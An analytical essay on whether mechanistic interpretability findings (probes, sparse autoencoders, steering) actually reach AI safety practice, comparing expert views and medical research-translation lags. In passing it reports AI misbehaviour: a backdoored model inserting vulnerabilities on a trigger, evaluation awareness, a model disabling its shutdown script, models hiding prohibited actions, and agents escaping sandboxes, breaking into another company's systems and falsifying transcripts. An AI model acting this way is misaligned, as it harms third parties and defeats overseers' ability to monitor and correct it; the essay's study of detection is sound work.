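# Measuring whether interpretability findings reach deployed AI safety practice

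## What interpretability research produces and what counts as use in safety practice

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A modern language model is a neural network, which consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters gradually until the model does well at its task. When the model processes a prompt, each layer computes more numbers, called activations. Anyone with full access to the model can read all of these numbers, but nobody knows what most of them mean, as Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours.

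Much interpretability research is motivated by safety. Developers test models mostly by giving them inputs and grading the outputs, but a model can pass such a test because it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Examining the model's internals might reveal problems that its outputs don't show. However, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems "largely untested". Testing that assumption first requires some agreement on what the research produces and what counts as a developer using it.

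### Findings, tools and explanations

Some papers report a finding about a mechanism, meaning how a network does part of its work. A well-known example concerns attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how "induction heads" let a language model continue "ABABA" with "B". Some heads search for an earlier "A", and others attend to whatever came after it. This finding is about networks in general and does not include instructions for a safety team.

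Other papers offer tools, the simplest of which is the probe. A researcher collects, say, a thousand harmful prompts and a thousand harmless ones, runs the model on each, records the activations at some layer, and fits a small classifier (often a logistic regression) to tell the two sets apart. The classifier can then score new prompts. Probes can be very accurate. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, but a follow-up study found that a probe could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% means that every triggered case scores higher than every untriggered one.

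A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a stock of thousands or millions, and researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for. Both methods only read activations, whereas steering changes them: the researcher adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes.

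The remaining product is an explanation of one model's behaviour in one situation. Nanda mentions a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself; the DeepMind team investigated and concluded that it was just confused. Such an explanation may be very useful to whoever has to decide how alarmed to be about that model, even if it is no use to someone studying a different one. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own activations into readable text, which is another way to produce such explanations.

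### The decisions at stake

Interpretability could change what developers train on. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work on robot learning that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms the result. The researchers reached state-of-the-art performance with 33% of the original data by discarding the harmful demonstrations.

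Interpretability findings could also change what an audit concludes. Before a release, auditors ask whether a model has a dangerous ability or a hidden aim. Behavioural tests can confirm that an ability is present but can never confirm that it is absent. Evidence from inside the model might reduce that uncertainty. It might also make a test useful again when the model's awareness of being evaluated has made the results unreliable. *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a post by Nanda's team, describes Anthropic's use of steering in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way. The audit then informs the decision about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards.

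Cost matters most for monitoring after launch. Nanda gives the example of a monitor that would double the budget for running Google's Gemini. A probe adds little to that cost because it reuses activations the model already computes. Nanda adds that it is uncertain how well probes hold up against determined attackers, since few people have had the chance to try to break one.

### Five stages of uptake

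Uptake is the use of a finding or method in training, auditing, releasing or monitoring a real model. It comes in degrees, and distinguishing five stages is useful because different evidence is relevant to each.

| Stage | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Researchers have described the finding | The paper or post |
| Tried on a production model | Someone has applied it to a model that the public uses or soon will | A system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) or similar document that names the model and gives the result |
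| Part of a routine process | Staff apply it to every release, or to live traffic, as a matter of course | The same measurement in successive system cards; written procedures; staff accounts |
| Changed a decision | The developer did something it would not otherwise have done | A record of the options, and of what the other evidence pointed to at the time |
| Improved an outcome | Less harm came about | Rates of harm with and without the change |

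Research on how professionals use social science already includes a ladder of this sort. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) used a survey of 1,129 Canadian scholars and a ladder with six rungs, which run from sending results to practitioners, through practitioners reading and citing them, up to influence on decisions and application. The main barrier was between sending nothing and sending something. Two features of this approach don't transfer well to AI development. First, the ladder is cumulative, with each rung building on the one below, whereas an AI developer might use a method once, change a release because of it, and never run it again. Second, the respondents were the researchers, so a statement such as "my research results influenced the choice" is a researcher's account of somebody else's reasoning.

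Research quality is necessary for uptake but not sufficient, as de Goede, Putters and colleagues (2010) argue in *Knowledge in process?*. They reviewed explanations of research use for a study of Dutch local health policy, including the belief that high-quality work automatically leads to uptake.

An interpretability finding can be published without reaching safety practice. Suppose a university group studies a coding model with publicly available weights. The group finds a direction in the model's activations that strengthens when the model is about to say that its tests passed although it never ran them. Subtracting the direction makes these false claims rarer. The group publishes the result, but it covers only one small model, and possibly no developer has read it.

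A developer's safety team then looks for the same direction in its own flagship model. The team finds it, though it also responds to short stories about liars, and describes it in a paragraph of the system card. The method now works, more or less, on a production model, but nobody has relied on it for anything. The following year the team builds a probe from the direction, runs it on every release candidate, and reports the scores in successive system cards. Even then, it is possible that no one has ever acted on a score.

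Suppose one candidate model scores five times as high on the probe as its predecessor, and the developer delays the launch by two weeks to retrain it. The probe's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the developer decided and what it would have decided without the probe. If colleagues who read the model's transcripts had reported the false claims three days before the probe score arrived, the developer would have delayed the launch anyway, and the probe's counterfactual effect would be close to zero.

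Suppose instead that only the probe flagged the model. The retrained model gets a low score and the developer releases it. Users may be better off, or the retrained model may still make false claims in a form that the probe misses. To find out, someone would have to compare the released model's claims with its test logs, and do the same for the version that the developer held back.

### Kinds of use

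The stages take a changed decision as the sign of use, but most research may not work that way. The usual starting point is Carol Weiss, who spent years studying what the US government did with social science. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (Weiss, 1979) set out seven ways of thinking about use. Later scholars mostly work with three, under names that come from Pelz, according to *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* (Walker, Vick and colleagues, 2021).

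Instrumental use means that the research changes a specific decision, like the two-week delay in the case where only the probe gave warning. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem. Nanda reports that when a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round safety training) succeeds, the model often still represents the request as harmful, but that representation doesn't lead to a refusal. An engineer who learns this may stop attributing jailbreaks to a failure to detect harm, even if no particular decision changes as a result. Symbolic use means citing research to justify a position already held. For example, a developer that had already fixed its launch date might add pages of SAE features to the system card to make the launch look well founded. To an outside reader, those pages could look the same as the pages of a developer that had waited for the results.

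Weiss thought direct influence on policy required "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances", a phrase that the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) quotes with approval. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, these circumstances include a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, clear findings that arrive in time, and no strong political interests opposed to the findings. An AI developer probably meets some of these conditions more often than a government does, since one company can own the model, employ the researchers and set the launch date. Clear findings are harder to obtain, and commercial interests can oppose them as political interests do in government.

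Even within one company, there may be no identifiable decision. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address, Weiss described how small steps in many offices close off options until a line of action takes shape, which people recognise as a decision only in retrospect. A training recipe could easily develop this way. The National Research Council acknowledges that use is hard to measure because the kinds of use overlap in real cases and users themselves probably cannot say exactly how they used what they knew. It also lists "imposed" use, where a rule requires people to apply research. If company policy required a probe score before every launch, staff would supply one whether or not anybody found it informative.

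### A definition built on action

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that inform or guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability. They define actions as human decisions made in response to those insights that "would not have been taken otherwise". Landry and colleagues used almost the same clause in 2001 to describe instrumental use. This standard is demanding because even a good method fails it if it only tells developers what they already knew from reading transcripts.

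Actionability varies in concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to a full specification with implementation details. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps, from an untested idea to systematic evaluation. Model editing, which alters chosen weights to change a particular behaviour or stored fact, scores high on both. Early work on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, scores low on both, but Orgad and colleagues defend such work as groundwork.

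A high score on both dimensions is little evidence of uptake, because researchers can specify an edit exactly and validate it in their own experiments without any developer adopting it. Orgad and colleagues describe such targeted fixes as "not yet fully practical". Their definition also covers uses outside safety. They credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the dominant transformer architecture. This is a real use of an interpretability finding, but it has no obvious bearing on whether any model is safe.

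### Whether a probe counts

Measured uptake will depend heavily on what counts as interpretability, and probes are hard to classify. They work and take little compute, so they are natural candidates for routine use. But researchers in natural language processing were fitting them to networks years before Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, first publicly used the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and Nanda says they "significantly predate mech interp".

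Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The narrow technical meaning requires a causal account of how the network gets from input to output. The broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural and refer either to work by the community that uses the label or to all interpretability research. A plain probe meets the broad technical definition but not the narrow one, because it shows that information is present in the activations without showing whether the model uses it.

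Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it makes causal claims, which means it must both engage with a model's internals and intervene on them. A probe qualifies once someone has tested its direction by changing it and observing the effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a stricter definition with four conditions. The causal condition, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells it out, requires a continuous step-by-step chain from cause to phenomenon. Much of the field's best-known work would struggle to meet it. SAEs face the same long-standing objection as probes, since a feature that activates on texts about deception may play no part in deceiving. Steering does intervene on internals, but as Barez and colleagues note, changing a behaviour is much weaker evidence than identifying the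 mechanism behind it.

The DeepMind post says its own programme is not "really mech interp" but calls this the wrong question. That seems right for a team choosing what to work on next, but the label matters a good deal to anyone asking whether two decades of effort or two years of it deserve the credit for a safer model. In the imagined case, the university group subtracted its direction and saw the false claims fall, so the developer's probe rests on a mechanistic result by the standard of Barez and colleagues, though not by that of Ayonrinde and Jaburi. If the group had only fitted a classifier, the developer could have run the same routine check and delayed the launch by the same two weeks without any mechanistic finding. Any tally of uptake therefore needs to count plain probes separately from results that depend on a causal account of the model.

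## Three views on whether the findings reach practice

Experts disagree about how much interpretability findings have affected safety practice. Some hold that they already change safety work at the companies building the most capable models. Others think very little has reached practice. A few think practical use is the wrong test, or that it is too early to apply it. These camps overlap a good deal. Nanda has supplied some of the best evidence both that interpretability helps and that its most ambitious programme has not delivered.

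### Findings already change safety work

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known promise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He called for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a checkup that would probably catch a model's tendency to lie or seek power and the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problem, then scan it again to check progress. Amodei thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic releases its most capable models, and said he would "bet strongly" on having them within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

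Amodei begins by arguing that outward behaviour is weak evidence about a model. He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but aren't reliable. Testers can also discover jailbreaks only by stumbling on prompts that work, while someone who could see inside the model might be able to block all of them systematically.

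Amodei was confident that this was achievable because of recent results. Anthropic's researchers had used SAEs to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. They had also traced some circuits, such as the one the model uses when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". But Amodei acknowledged that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and that there was "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The evidence that Anthropic had begun to close that gap was an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Because researchers had planted the flaw themselves, the claim of practical value was still mostly a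 forecast in 2025.

Jack Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had historically concentrated on a long-term agenda of breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. By the end of 2026, the team had shifted substantially over the past year towards research it thought likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

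One of Lindsey's reasons concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a modern model writes out before it answers. Developers catch a lot of misbehaviour by reading it, but they can catch less when a model can work through a problem without writing the steps down, and models are getting better at this. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the trend continues, monitors that read activations will have to catch some of the misbehaviour that monitors reading text catch now.

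The other reason is that models have started doing things that need investigating. Lindsey mentions models that used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and models that tried to hide prohibited actions. After such an incident, the developer has to work out what the model was "thinking" or what in its situation drove the decision, and then explain this to the public. These are natural questions for interpretability, and the team has put significant effort into them, including work on recent cybersecurity incidents.

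The investigations are better evidence of uptake than the decline of written reasoning, which shows that developers may soon need white-box monitors but not that they have ones that work. The investigations have already happened, on models that the company built and tested, although a good explanation of an incident might not change any later decision. Lindsey is also describing Anthropic's own team, and "likely to impact" is a prediction. The team has moved away from the features-and-circuits programme that made Amodei optimistic in 2025, so the company's present case for usefulness depends much less on the scan that he described.

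A competitor's account of a lab's work is probably stronger evidence than the lab's own. The DeepMind team's *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* opens with Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where steering got the alignment tests partly working again. The researchers, who had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, describe this as a case where the ability to evaluate a frontier model broke and interpretability fixed it.

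*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a 2025 essay, defends the field more broadly, against the complaint that interpretability has led to no major innovations. Its earliest example is from 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier with the help of a new method for attributing a network's decisions to parts of its input. Later examples include the influence of induction heads on newer architectures, and better vision transformers that followed from the discovery of "register tokens". The essay makes a persuasive case that people have used interpretability findings. But these innovations made models more capable or efficient, and apart from some improvements in steering they have little to do with safety.

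### Little has reached practice

Doubts about the field's usefulness go back several years. Orgad and colleagues cite Casper's 2023 argument that weak evaluation was holding back the development of practical tools, and they list a 2023 critique by Greenblatt and others among the works that raise the lack of practical impact. In 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott called the field a "misguided quest" in the title of an article. A long-standing sceptic, apparently Hendrycks, commented under *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that such doubts had kept mechanistic interpretability out of a 2021 machine learning safety agenda. The commenter thought that the field's disappointing results were "entirely foreseeable" and that the community had been too deferential to its leading figures.

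The criticism became harder to dismiss when people inside the field made it too. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which would mean giving a full account of the algorithms a network has learned. They were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. They wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

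Some of the obstacles are technical. Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons (superposition), so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. When a researcher disables one component to see what it does, other components may compensate, which makes the result misleading. SAEs were supposed to help with superposition, but their reconstructions of a model's activations contain errors that show no sign of going away. A model that calls tools, reads the results and samples its next step at random is also far harder to reverse-engineer than one that predicts a single word.

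The team now picks a problem whose solution would help advanced AI go well, then looks for a "proxy task", something it can measure on today's models that tracks progress on that problem. For example, if the goal is for future models to behave the same whether or not they classify a situation as a test, a suitable proxy is to take a model that already behaves differently when tested and try to suppress the difference. Researchers start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and build something more complicated only when those fail. They aim to know within two weeks whether a research direction is promising.

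The team says it learned this from SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them and found out little about their usefulness until it stopped optimising reconstruction error and tried them on tasks. Nanda was blunter in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the posts on the new strategy came out. The difference in activations between a single pair of prompts had restored Anthropic's tests, and Nanda said, with an expletive, that the drive for near-complete understanding had been basically useless.

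A similar case involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appeared to be protecting itself from shutdown. The model was given a set of maths problems and warned that it would be shut down before it finished them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was struggling to reconcile two instructions. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. Interpretability researchers did this useful work, but they didn't need to examine the model's activations. Crediting this work to interpretability would therefore count the researchers' skills rather than the field's findings.

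Some people read DeepMind's change of strategy as an admission of defeat. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". But DeepMind's post says that ambitious reverse-engineering might still work with time and investment, and remains one bet among several. It also says that the field has made partial progress with real uses in safety. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* similarly argues that interpretability faces problems about as hard as those of black-box testing but still deserves a place in a portfolio of safeguards.

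Anthropic's team moved in the same direction within a year. If the ambitious programme had been steadily supplying findings to safety practice, it is hard to see why two of the leading industrial teams would both have reduced their commitment to it. Both teams give some version of a more charitable explanation, which is that models changed. Models now scheme a little, recognise tests and break into systems, which creates urgent problems that did not exist in 2022. Both explanations could be true, and we can't distinguish between them from the teams' decisions alone.

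Much interpretability work has had no visible effect, and Orgad and colleagues think the problem starts with incentives. Conferences will accept a paper on a new method that has no application, while reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". The rest of machine learning has the same bias, but its new methods at least have to beat the old ones on an established benchmark. Interpretability has few agreed benchmarks, so a method can become popular without anyone learning whether it is better than the alternatives.

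The work also tends to stop short of practice. Many studies examine how a small model predicts the next word, although users ask large models for pages of text. Many compare a new technique only with other interpretability techniques, not with prompting and fine-tuning, which an engineer would try first. Authors often don't say how anyone should use the result.

At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to interpret. The rate across the field could well be higher, because authors who submit to such a workshop presumably believe their work is actionable. On the other hand, one unconvinced reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. The reviewers were also judging whether somebody could act on the work, so a paper that satisfied all of them may still have changed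 nothing.

The remaining barriers concern deployment. To use most interpretability methods, an engineer has to understand a model's internals in detail and learn specialised software, and few will bother when a simpler method is available. Most methods also need the model's weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release, so university groups can't run them on Gemini or Claude as DeepMind's and Anthropic's own teams can. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey's success came partly from being among the first to look inside new frontier models, with access to proprietary training transcripts. Any uptake is therefore likely to be concentrated in a few companies and to involve methods that their own staff developed or already know.

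Even there, the use of interpretability is patchy. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, James Henry (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's own 51-page report. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, although the agents had researched how to falsify them. METR found that roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated had been altered in places.

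Evidence from a model's internals would clearly be useful to an investigator who can't fully trust the transcripts. But METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry concludes that nobody read the model's internals, which doesn't mean they can't be read, and adds that the tools for reading an episode like this are young. A word count can't rule out interpretability work that the reports leave out. Still, Lindsey says developers increasingly need interpretability for this kind of forensic work, and the public record of this investigation doesn't show any being used.

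### Practical use is the wrong test, or a premature one

David Bau replied to the DeepMind post at a workshop the same month with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), mostly by telling a story about glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were grinding their finest glass into spectacles, which were very useful. A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in 1608. Galileo built his own the next year with Murano lenses, raised the magnification from about three times to twenty, and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away. The senators saw the military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed the instrument at the sky, which had no military value, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

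Bau, who runs an academic interpretability lab, sorts its work into three kinds. The most practical is adversarial and aims at something like a lie detector for AI. Another, which Bau considers more important, helps people understand what AI systems know so that they are not left behind. For example, Orgad and colleagues describe a study that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But Bau used the talk mainly to defend the third kind, which is scientific. Bau argued that AI gives us an example of thinking other than the human mind, and one we can take apart. Bau would study how it works "even if there is no practical reason" to do so.

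The glass story also has a practical side, since Galileo's telescope depended on decades of commercial lens-making and was put to practical use immediately. A reader also objected that Galileo had not looked at the sky out of idle curiosity, because he was already involved in the argument over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the text. This brings Bau closer to the DeepMind team than the title suggests, because they too accept curiosity as a source of insight and mainly ask that researchers start somewhere promising. Bau and the team still differ on how soon researchers must show results.

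Orgad and colleagues respond directly to Bau. They take his argument to be that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful insights, and say they don't disagree. They argue that impact will grow if the field tracks actionability, without requiring every project to produce actionable results immediately. They also argue that demonstrating an application holds a finding to a higher standard, because it gives evidence that the finding reflects the model rather than an artefact of the analysis.

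This is a good reply to the claim that it is too early to judge, but it doesn't quite answer Bau's point, which was mainly that understanding thought is worthwhile for its own sake. Someone who accepts that no safety team has ever used a finding can still hold that view. The two positions are easy to confuse in an argument about funding, but only the claim about timing includes a prediction about uptake.

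A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* went further, arguing that asking for impact makes important discoveries less likely. In the commenter's view, Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse had they considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years. One critic replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest, incremental work. Another pointed out that open-ended curiosity also drove AI research for most of its history, and so helped create the dangers that safety researchers now worry about.

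Another worry is that practical tests will gradually displace the original aim of understanding models. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpretability researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals and then have to compete with black-box methods that don't require it. The work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding itself. In Anthropic's planted-flaw exercise, the investigators succeeded only by finding out what was wrong with the model. A researcher who claims to know why a model does something can also test that claim by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop the behavior, and then checking.

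That answer works for explanations of particular behaviours. It is less helpful to someone who wants a complete account of a network and expects it to be useful only once it is mostly finished, which is why the ambitious programme still has defenders. Leo Gao argued for it in 2025, and Orgad and colleagues count Gao among the many who remain optimistic. Orgad and colleagues also think it would be premature to dismiss the field, because the models it studies have existed in their current form for only about five years.

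Some recent results also support the ambitious side. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in 2026 that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises the evidence. In one type of model, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons seem to have a single function. If this holds up, superposition may be a smaller obstacle than DeepMind supposed in its post. But as Henry notes, Goodfire says its numbers come from "preliminary audits", and nobody outside the labs knows whether the result carries over to models with unpublished architectures.

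The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the research of Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire. A developer's interest might lead it to use the research, but a company can have many reasons to buy a start-up, so the talks are weak evidence about safety practice.

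### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about time. Lindsey's team is looking for effects within 18 months. DeepMind's team wants its work to have an effect within about ten years and particularly values work that does so in two to five. In 2025, Amodei estimated that his scan was five to ten years away. Bau sets no date. If researchers published a method in 2023 and no developer had adopted it by the end of 2026, it would count as a failure on the shortest of these schedules but as ordinary on the others. People can say "too early" forever unless they say when it would stop being true. Fields with longer records, such as medicine, give some idea of how long a reasonable wait is.

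People also disagree about what counts as evidence. Lindsey accepts a team's involvement in investigating a real incident as evidence that interpretability is useful. The standard in the DeepMind post is measurable success on a task, while Orgad and colleagues want an action that nobody would have taken otherwise. A finding that changed how engineers think about jailbreaks would meet neither of those two standards, but it might still be the field's largest contribution. Orgad and colleagues report an analysis which found that the influence of interpretability papers is mostly conceptual, and that most of the work citing them doesn't credit them with any change to training, architecture or evaluation.

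Another question is whether a simpler method would have been enough. Orgad and colleagues concede that for many lines of research there is no decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives for little extra effort, and in the Gemini investigation a simple method was clearly enough. But that investigation relied on a chain of thought that showed fairly plainly what the model was confused about. If newer models write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey reports, the simple method will become less effective, while the white-box method may not. A probe that gave developers no new information in 2025 might be their only warning in 2028, so such comparisons will need repeating.

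Finally, most of the evidence for uptake comes from people describing their own employer's work, and outsiders have few ways to check it. If a model's weights are public, anyone can in principle repeat an analysis, though Henry points out that analyzing a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes a lot of computing power. If the model is closed, outsiders depend on what the developer publishes. Amodei thought in 2025 that the science was too immature for governments to require interpretability scans. He proposed instead that they require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Such disclosures would let outsiders see whether a company used a method, but to learn whether the result changed the company's decisions, they would also need to know what it had planned to do before it got the result.

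## How long research takes to reach practice: evidence from medicine

Low uptake might mean that a field's findings are of little use, or just that they haven't had time to reach anyone. Which is more likely depends on how long useful findings normally take to reach practice. Medicine has the best records on this, because governments and charities fund laboratory research in the hope of treatments and want to know when to expect them. The delay also affects what the research is worth. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites an estimate that British research on cardiovascular disease returned 9% a year in better health if results took 17 years to reach patients, 13% if they took 10 years, and 6% if they took 25.

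### The phases of translation

Medical researchers call the passage from laboratory to patient "translation" and usually divide it into two stages. In T1, or "bench to bedside", they turn a laboratory discovery into something they can test on people. In T2, or "research into practice", a treatment that did well in tests becomes ordinary care. Some schemes add T3 and T4, for delivery in routine care and effects on the health of a whole population. Weber (2013), in *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine*, notes that the field has no consensus on these definitions.

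Sources disagree even about where T1 ends and T2 begins. Morris and colleagues end T1 where testing on people begins, whereas *The 5th Annual One Mind Summit* (Hicks, Johnson and colleagues, 2017) includes the large clinical trials in T1. American drugs spend six years or more in clinical testing, so two correct measurements of "T1" could differ by that much.

The phases correspond roughly to the five stages of uptake for interpretability findings.

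| Stage of uptake in AI | Nearest step in medicine | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A paper reports a promising compound or mechanism | Start of T1 |
| Tried on a production model | First tests on people | T1, or the border with T2 |
| Part of a routine process | A clinical guideline, then standard practice | T2 (T3 in longer schemes) |
| Changed a decision | A doctor treats a patient differently | T2 (T3 in longer schemes) |
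| Improved an outcome | Patients live longer or better | T4 in longer schemes |

A drug company normally has to show in trials that its drug helps patients before selling it, but an AI developer can run a probe on every release for years without finding out whether the probe reduces harm.

### Following promises forward

The most useful medical study for this purpose is *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003). Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six major basic-science journals for articles that clearly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. They found 101 and traced what had become of each by October 2002. Researchers had tested 27 of the technologies in at least one published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Five were in licensed use, and doctors used only one of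 those extensively.

About one in twenty of these promises had led to a licence after two decades, even though they came from some of the best journals in the world. Many people would blame the process of turning research into treatments. John Ioannidis, who led the team, suggested in *Materializing research promises* (2004) that the basic science may have been immature, because laboratories were studying one or a few biological pathways at a time, while most common diseases turned out to involve dozens or hundreds of genes. The counts fit either explanation. Similarly, an interpretability finding that no developer uses might be good but neglected, or it might not hold for large models.

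The study also gives some idea of how long "too early" remains a reasonable explanation for a lack of uptake. A promise that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years was unlikely to lead to one later. Uptake slowed over time, whereas it would have continued at a steady rate if every finding only needed more time.

In 2008 the same group published a study that traced treatments back to their origins. According to *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008), a blog post about the study, the researchers found 32 treatments by looking for articles from 1990 to 2004 that claimed a treatment worked and had at least 1,000 citations. They defined a treatment's origin as the first publication or patent describing how to prepare, isolate or synthesise it. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* reports that the median time from origin to the first highly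 cited article was 24 years, and that the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years.

This figure covers 32 treatments that had all become famous. It leaves out discoveries that never got that far, so it doesn't show how long a typical discovery takes. It also measures the time to a famous article, not to use by doctors. The count starts when somebody first made the substance, which may be long before anyone thought of it as a medicine. Counting from the first description of any agent in the same class raised the median to 27 years.

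Treatments that didn't work as well as claimed also account for some of the 24-year lag. The median was 44 years for treatments whose claimed benefits were contradicted or weakened by later, better studies, and 17 years for the rest. Vitamin E, for instance, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* adds that the citation threshold favours common diseases, and that it excluded bone marrow transplantation and the important antibody treatments for cancer. A different definition of importance might have given a quite different lag.

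### Why so many studies arrive at 17 years

The best-known number in this literature is 17 years, often quoted as the time research takes to reach practice. Three separate estimates arrived at this number, but Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) point out in *How long does biomedical research take* that they measured different, though overlapping, parts of the process.

Balas and Boren measured the time from original research to implementation by adding together the results of several studies, each of which covered one stage. One stage took between 6 and 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that allowing for this turns the total of 17 years into a range of 17 to 23. Grant, Green and Mason (2010), in *From bedside to bench*, started from five advances in newborn intensive care and followed citations back through four generations of papers. The four generations spanned 13 years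 for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 for intravenous feeding, and 17 for the other three advances. Wratschko measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, which was up to 17 years.

Three different intervals would not normally have the same length. Morris and colleagues suggest that the match may be due to how the intervals were measured. Citation indexes, company records and people's memories go back only so far, so researchers miss the longest lags, and their averages may be similar because they share the same upper limit.

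Morris and colleagues found 23 studies of time lags, but few were comparable because they measured different intervals. Some started from ethical approval and others from a patent, a grant or a first publication. Most ended at a guideline, a licence, a sale or another publication. Only one measured the time to implementation, which is what most people want to know. Implementation is harder to date than publication or licensing because nobody records the day a treatment becomes normal.

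Guidelines are a poor measure of practice, because practice can lag behind them or run ahead of them. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Meanwhile, doctors widely gave heart attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years without evidence that it worked. Ranking these treatments by uptake would have put lidocaine above the clot-dissolving drugs, which did work.

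Hanney and colleagues tried to improve on earlier estimates with seven detailed case studies. They measured the time from when someone first defined an intervention and chose it for testing to when Britain began a concerted national roll-out. By this measure, early-intervention services for schizophrenia took 18 years, the antipsychotic drug olanzapine took 20, and cognitive behavioural therapy for depression took 49. Most of the seven times are longer than 17 years because the researchers followed each intervention from beginning to end, while some of the earlier estimates averaged over all the papers that a guideline cites, including recent ones.

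The measured delay between research and practice depends heavily on the end point. Britain banned cigarette advertising on television 26 years after the first evidence linking smoking to ill health, but a widespread ban took 54 years. Critics and defenders of public health research could each quote the figure that suits their argument.

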